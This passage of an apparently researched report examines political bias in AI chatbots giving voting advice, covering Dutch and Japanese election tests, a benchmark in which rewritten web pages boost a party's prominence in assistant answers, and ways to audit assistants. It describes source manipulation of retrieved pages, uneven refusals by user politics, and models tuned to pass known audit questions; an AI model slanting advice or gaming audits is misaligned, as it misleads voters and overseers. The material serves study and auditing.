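Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Four other parties almost never came first, even when a voter profile matched their positions exactly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called this a "vacuum cleaner effect" because one party on each side drew in the voters around it.

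If the test covered 15 parties equally, a perfect adviser would have put those two first in about 13% of cases, so the distortion was large. But the 56% figure can't be used to estimate how many real voters would get bad advice, because forecasts had the same two parties winning the most seats, and many real users would have supported one of them anyway. The voting aids are also an imperfect standard, since their results depend on which statements they include.

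The two errors also nearly cancelled out on a left-right scale. An audit that scored answers only on that scale, as American audits often do, might have found little lean, even though centre parties lost almost all their recommendations. In a country with many parties, auditors need to count the recommendations for each party.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a chatbot picks a party that matches the user's political side and seems a safe choice. That would explain why the chatbots recommended the two large parties, but not why they often recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage.

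The authority asked companies to stop their assistants from giving voting advice. Stopping this advice could also have drawbacks. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that in his team's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu recommends asking a chatbot about the parties but not asking it to choose one.

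University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when researchers gave them a news outlet's candidate test from the 2022 Danish election. The test had been public for years, so the models might have seen its questions in training.

### Voting advice in Japan

A larger test took place in the final week of the campaign for Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 prompts to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each prompt described a man or woman in an urban or rural part of one of 11 regions, and 96% of the prompts also gave the person's opinion on one of 12 issues. The models had to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

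Changing the person's opinion could shift recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for other characteristics such as gender. Opposing an amendment to the constitution made the models 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, depending on the model. At least two other parties held equally left-wing positions on that issue, but the models mostly did not recommend them. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested four newer models in March, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

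When the question included no opinion, the models did not consistently lean left. GPT-4o Mini and two versions of Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of answers, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused more than half the time. An auditor who asked only this question would have missed the preference for the Communist Party.

Refusals were also uneven. GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of users with right-leaning opinions and 16% of those with left-leaning ones. It refused 38% of users with right-leaning opinions on foreign workers. An audit that discarded refusals would miss this difference.

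Miyazaki and Hall trace the models' preference for the Communist Party to the sources available online. The party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are open to the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, while major Japanese news outlets block those programs. The party's site was among those the models cited most, and the models often classed *Akahata* as independent journalism. The mistake is understandable because *Akahata* has a newspaper's layout and publishes news articles and signed editorials.

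The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites, which were its main type of source in 42% of answers. Both versions of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, yet they produced the largest shifts towards the Communist Party. Letting Grok search X as well as the web changed no party's share by more than 2 points. A more direct test would be to remove the Communist Party's site from the search results and check whether the recommendations change.

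The models had to choose exactly one party, so even a slight preference among similar parties could produce nearly unanimous answers. The researchers also used the API and short, single-issue prompts, whereas a voter might mention several concerns and ask follow-up questions. They wrote only one statement for each side of an issue. Tens of thousands of answers make the estimates precise for those statements, but the models might have chosen another party if the wording had been different.

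### Pages written for assistants to cite

A campaign can change the web pages an AI assistant reads, though not the assistant's model or instructions. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means rewriting a page so that AI-written answers make more use of it. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested whether GEO could make a party more prominent in answers about the 2024 US presidential election and Japan's 2026 election.

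The researchers began with the web pages that Google or an AI model had found for each question at the time. A typical American question had about nine usable pages, and a Japanese one about 63. An AI model rewrote one page to favour a chosen party, and the researchers left the others unchanged. Then GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question from the original pages and from the altered set. The researchers repeated this three times and also compared two sets of answers generated from the original pages, to measure chance variation.

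They tested 11 ways of rewriting a page, in four categories. The figures below are average changes in percentage points across the three models. The American column shows the Democratic Party's share of the text about parties, which was 54.4% before the rewrite. The Japanese column shows how often answers mentioned a party chosen from the three with the fewest votes, which was 28.6% of the time.

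| Type of rewrite | What it changes | United States | Japan, small parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Headings, order and summaries | +1.5 | +4.1 |
| Argument | Contrasts with rivals, replies to objections | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Evidence | Quotations, statistics and named sources | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Style | Wording | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The effects were small, but a small party could gain a lot relative to where it started. With better-structured pages, the share of answers that gave such a party the most text rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. Adding evidence to a page did less for a party's prominence than reorganising the page, even though chatbots changed more minds when they used facts and evidence.

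Rewriting worked only when the instructions named the party to promote. Of the American pages, 92% mentioned both major parties, so improving a page in general did not help either party in particular. When the instructions named a party, 24 of 36 comparisons showed a significant gain. That fell to 18 after the researchers adjusted for repeated answers to the same question and for the number of tests.

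The experiment measured how prominent a party was, not whether the text was favourable, so a page that attacked a party could also raise that party's score. Zhang and Xiao did not publish the rewritten pages online, because real voters might have seen them. The results therefore assume that the assistant has already found the page, but a real campaign would first have to get it found. But a campaign could rewrite many pages, while the researchers changed only one at a time.

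Campaigns have plenty of opportunity to try. In the Japanese data, 25% to 44% of citations were to self-published sites, such as those of parties and candidates, and up to 22% were to open platforms where anyone can post. Government agencies and other independent institutions accounted for no more than 3%. In the American Google results, institutions made up 39% and self-published sites 5%, though the countries and types of search differ too much to compare directly.

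The user's politics mattered more than any single page. GPT-4o mini gave the Democratic Party 61.1% of the text about parties when the prompt described a Democrat, and 49.5% when it described a Republican. The gap was about 3 points for the other two models.

Saved pages also help auditors find the cause of a lean. If several models read the same pages and only one favours a party, the cause is probably the model or its instructions. If the lean appears only when a model reads certain pages, the pages are the more likely cause. Zhang and Xiao could reuse the pages Grok had cited in Japan even though the original Grok models were no longer available.

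### What outsiders cannot see

A test account doesn't have a real user's history, so an auditor may never get the personalised answers that voters see. A company could also slant only the answers it gives in one state. If a slant of 0.5 SD reached 2% of accounts, it would average 0.01 SD across a national sample, and an auditor would need about 160,000 answers per set to detect it. An auditor who suspected that state and tested it separately would need only 64 per set.

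Brief changes are also easy to miss. A weekly audit has a two-in-seven chance of catching a slant that lasts two days. A daily test with 64 answers could usually detect a change of 0.5 SD from one day to the next. At the 5% level, it would raise a false alarm about once every 20 days, so the auditor should repeat the test before announcing a change.

An audit of answers also doesn't measure their effect on users, many of whom may never ask the questions in the test. Measuring that effect requires an experiment on people, which must be very large if the effect is small. If people split evenly between two candidates, detecting a one-point shift in vote choice takes about 40,000 people per group. Detecting a change in turnout as small as the 0.39 points from Facebook's reminder takes about 263,000 per group. Few researchers could recruit that many people without a company's help.

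### Access that would help

Researchers need a complete log of the instructions a model receives, and they also need to know how many people ask about each race, in which states and when. Anthropic has published some totals of this kind, and other companies could do the same without releasing any conversations. Neither the log nor the totals would show what the assistant told a particular voter.

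A permanent panel of volunteers could install a browser extension like the one in the Princeton audit and run the same test every day. The panel could include enough people in competitive states to detect a local slant. But volunteers may differ from other users, and a browser extension can't record what people do in a phone app.

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant to measure effects on opinion. A joint experiment with a company could test a real product with many more people. Researchers could randomly give consenting users one of two accurate answers to the same political question, then survey those users and check their turnout records. The researchers should control the analysis and publication, as researchers did in the Meta collaboration, and get a record of everything the company changes during the experiment.

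### Weak points of an audit

Conversations with an assistant can reveal a person's politics, health and family problems. Sending an auditor's questions through a volunteer's account is safer than collecting the volunteer's own conversations, but a personalised answer may still repeat private details. The extension could remove these before sending the answer to the auditor, and the auditor could publish only totals for large groups. Publishing only those totals would make it harder to study small places, where a slanted answer about a judge or ballot measure might matter most.

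A company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well without changing how it answers others. Auditors can write new questions for each election and send them from ordinary accounts, so the company can't easily recognise the test. But keeping the questions secret prevents other researchers from checking them. An auditor could describe the method beforehand and publish the questions after the election.

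AI models that score the answers may have their own political lean. That bias matters less when an auditor compares two sets of answers, but it could make a neutral assistant appear to lean. The researchers in Japan avoided this problem by counting which party each answer named, but that method can't measure the tone of an answer about a candidate's record.

Swapping the parties' names can expose a judge's lean. Suppose a judge scores an answer +1, meaning it slightly favours Republicans, and scores it −2 after the names are swapped. An unbiased judge's two scores would add up to zero. These average −0.5, which suggests that the judge leans half a point towards Democrats. The test works best for general language, because swapping the names in a factual answer may make it false. People from both parties should therefore score a sample of the answers too.

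The choice of auditor is also political. A company that hires its own auditor, as the White House accord allows, can avoid a strict one. A government agency might define neutrality in a way that suits the party in power. In March 2026, the Dutch interior minister explained that the government had stayed out of voting aids for this reason (Bikker and Heerma 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*). The minister had spoken to AI companies after the data protection authority's test, but no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that gave unreliable information.

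It would be safer to have several auditors, including researchers whom the companies do not pay and a regulator independent of ministers. They could score the same saved answers separately and publish their disagreements. If reviewers from opposing parties found the same lean, it would be harder for the company to dismiss the result as partisan.
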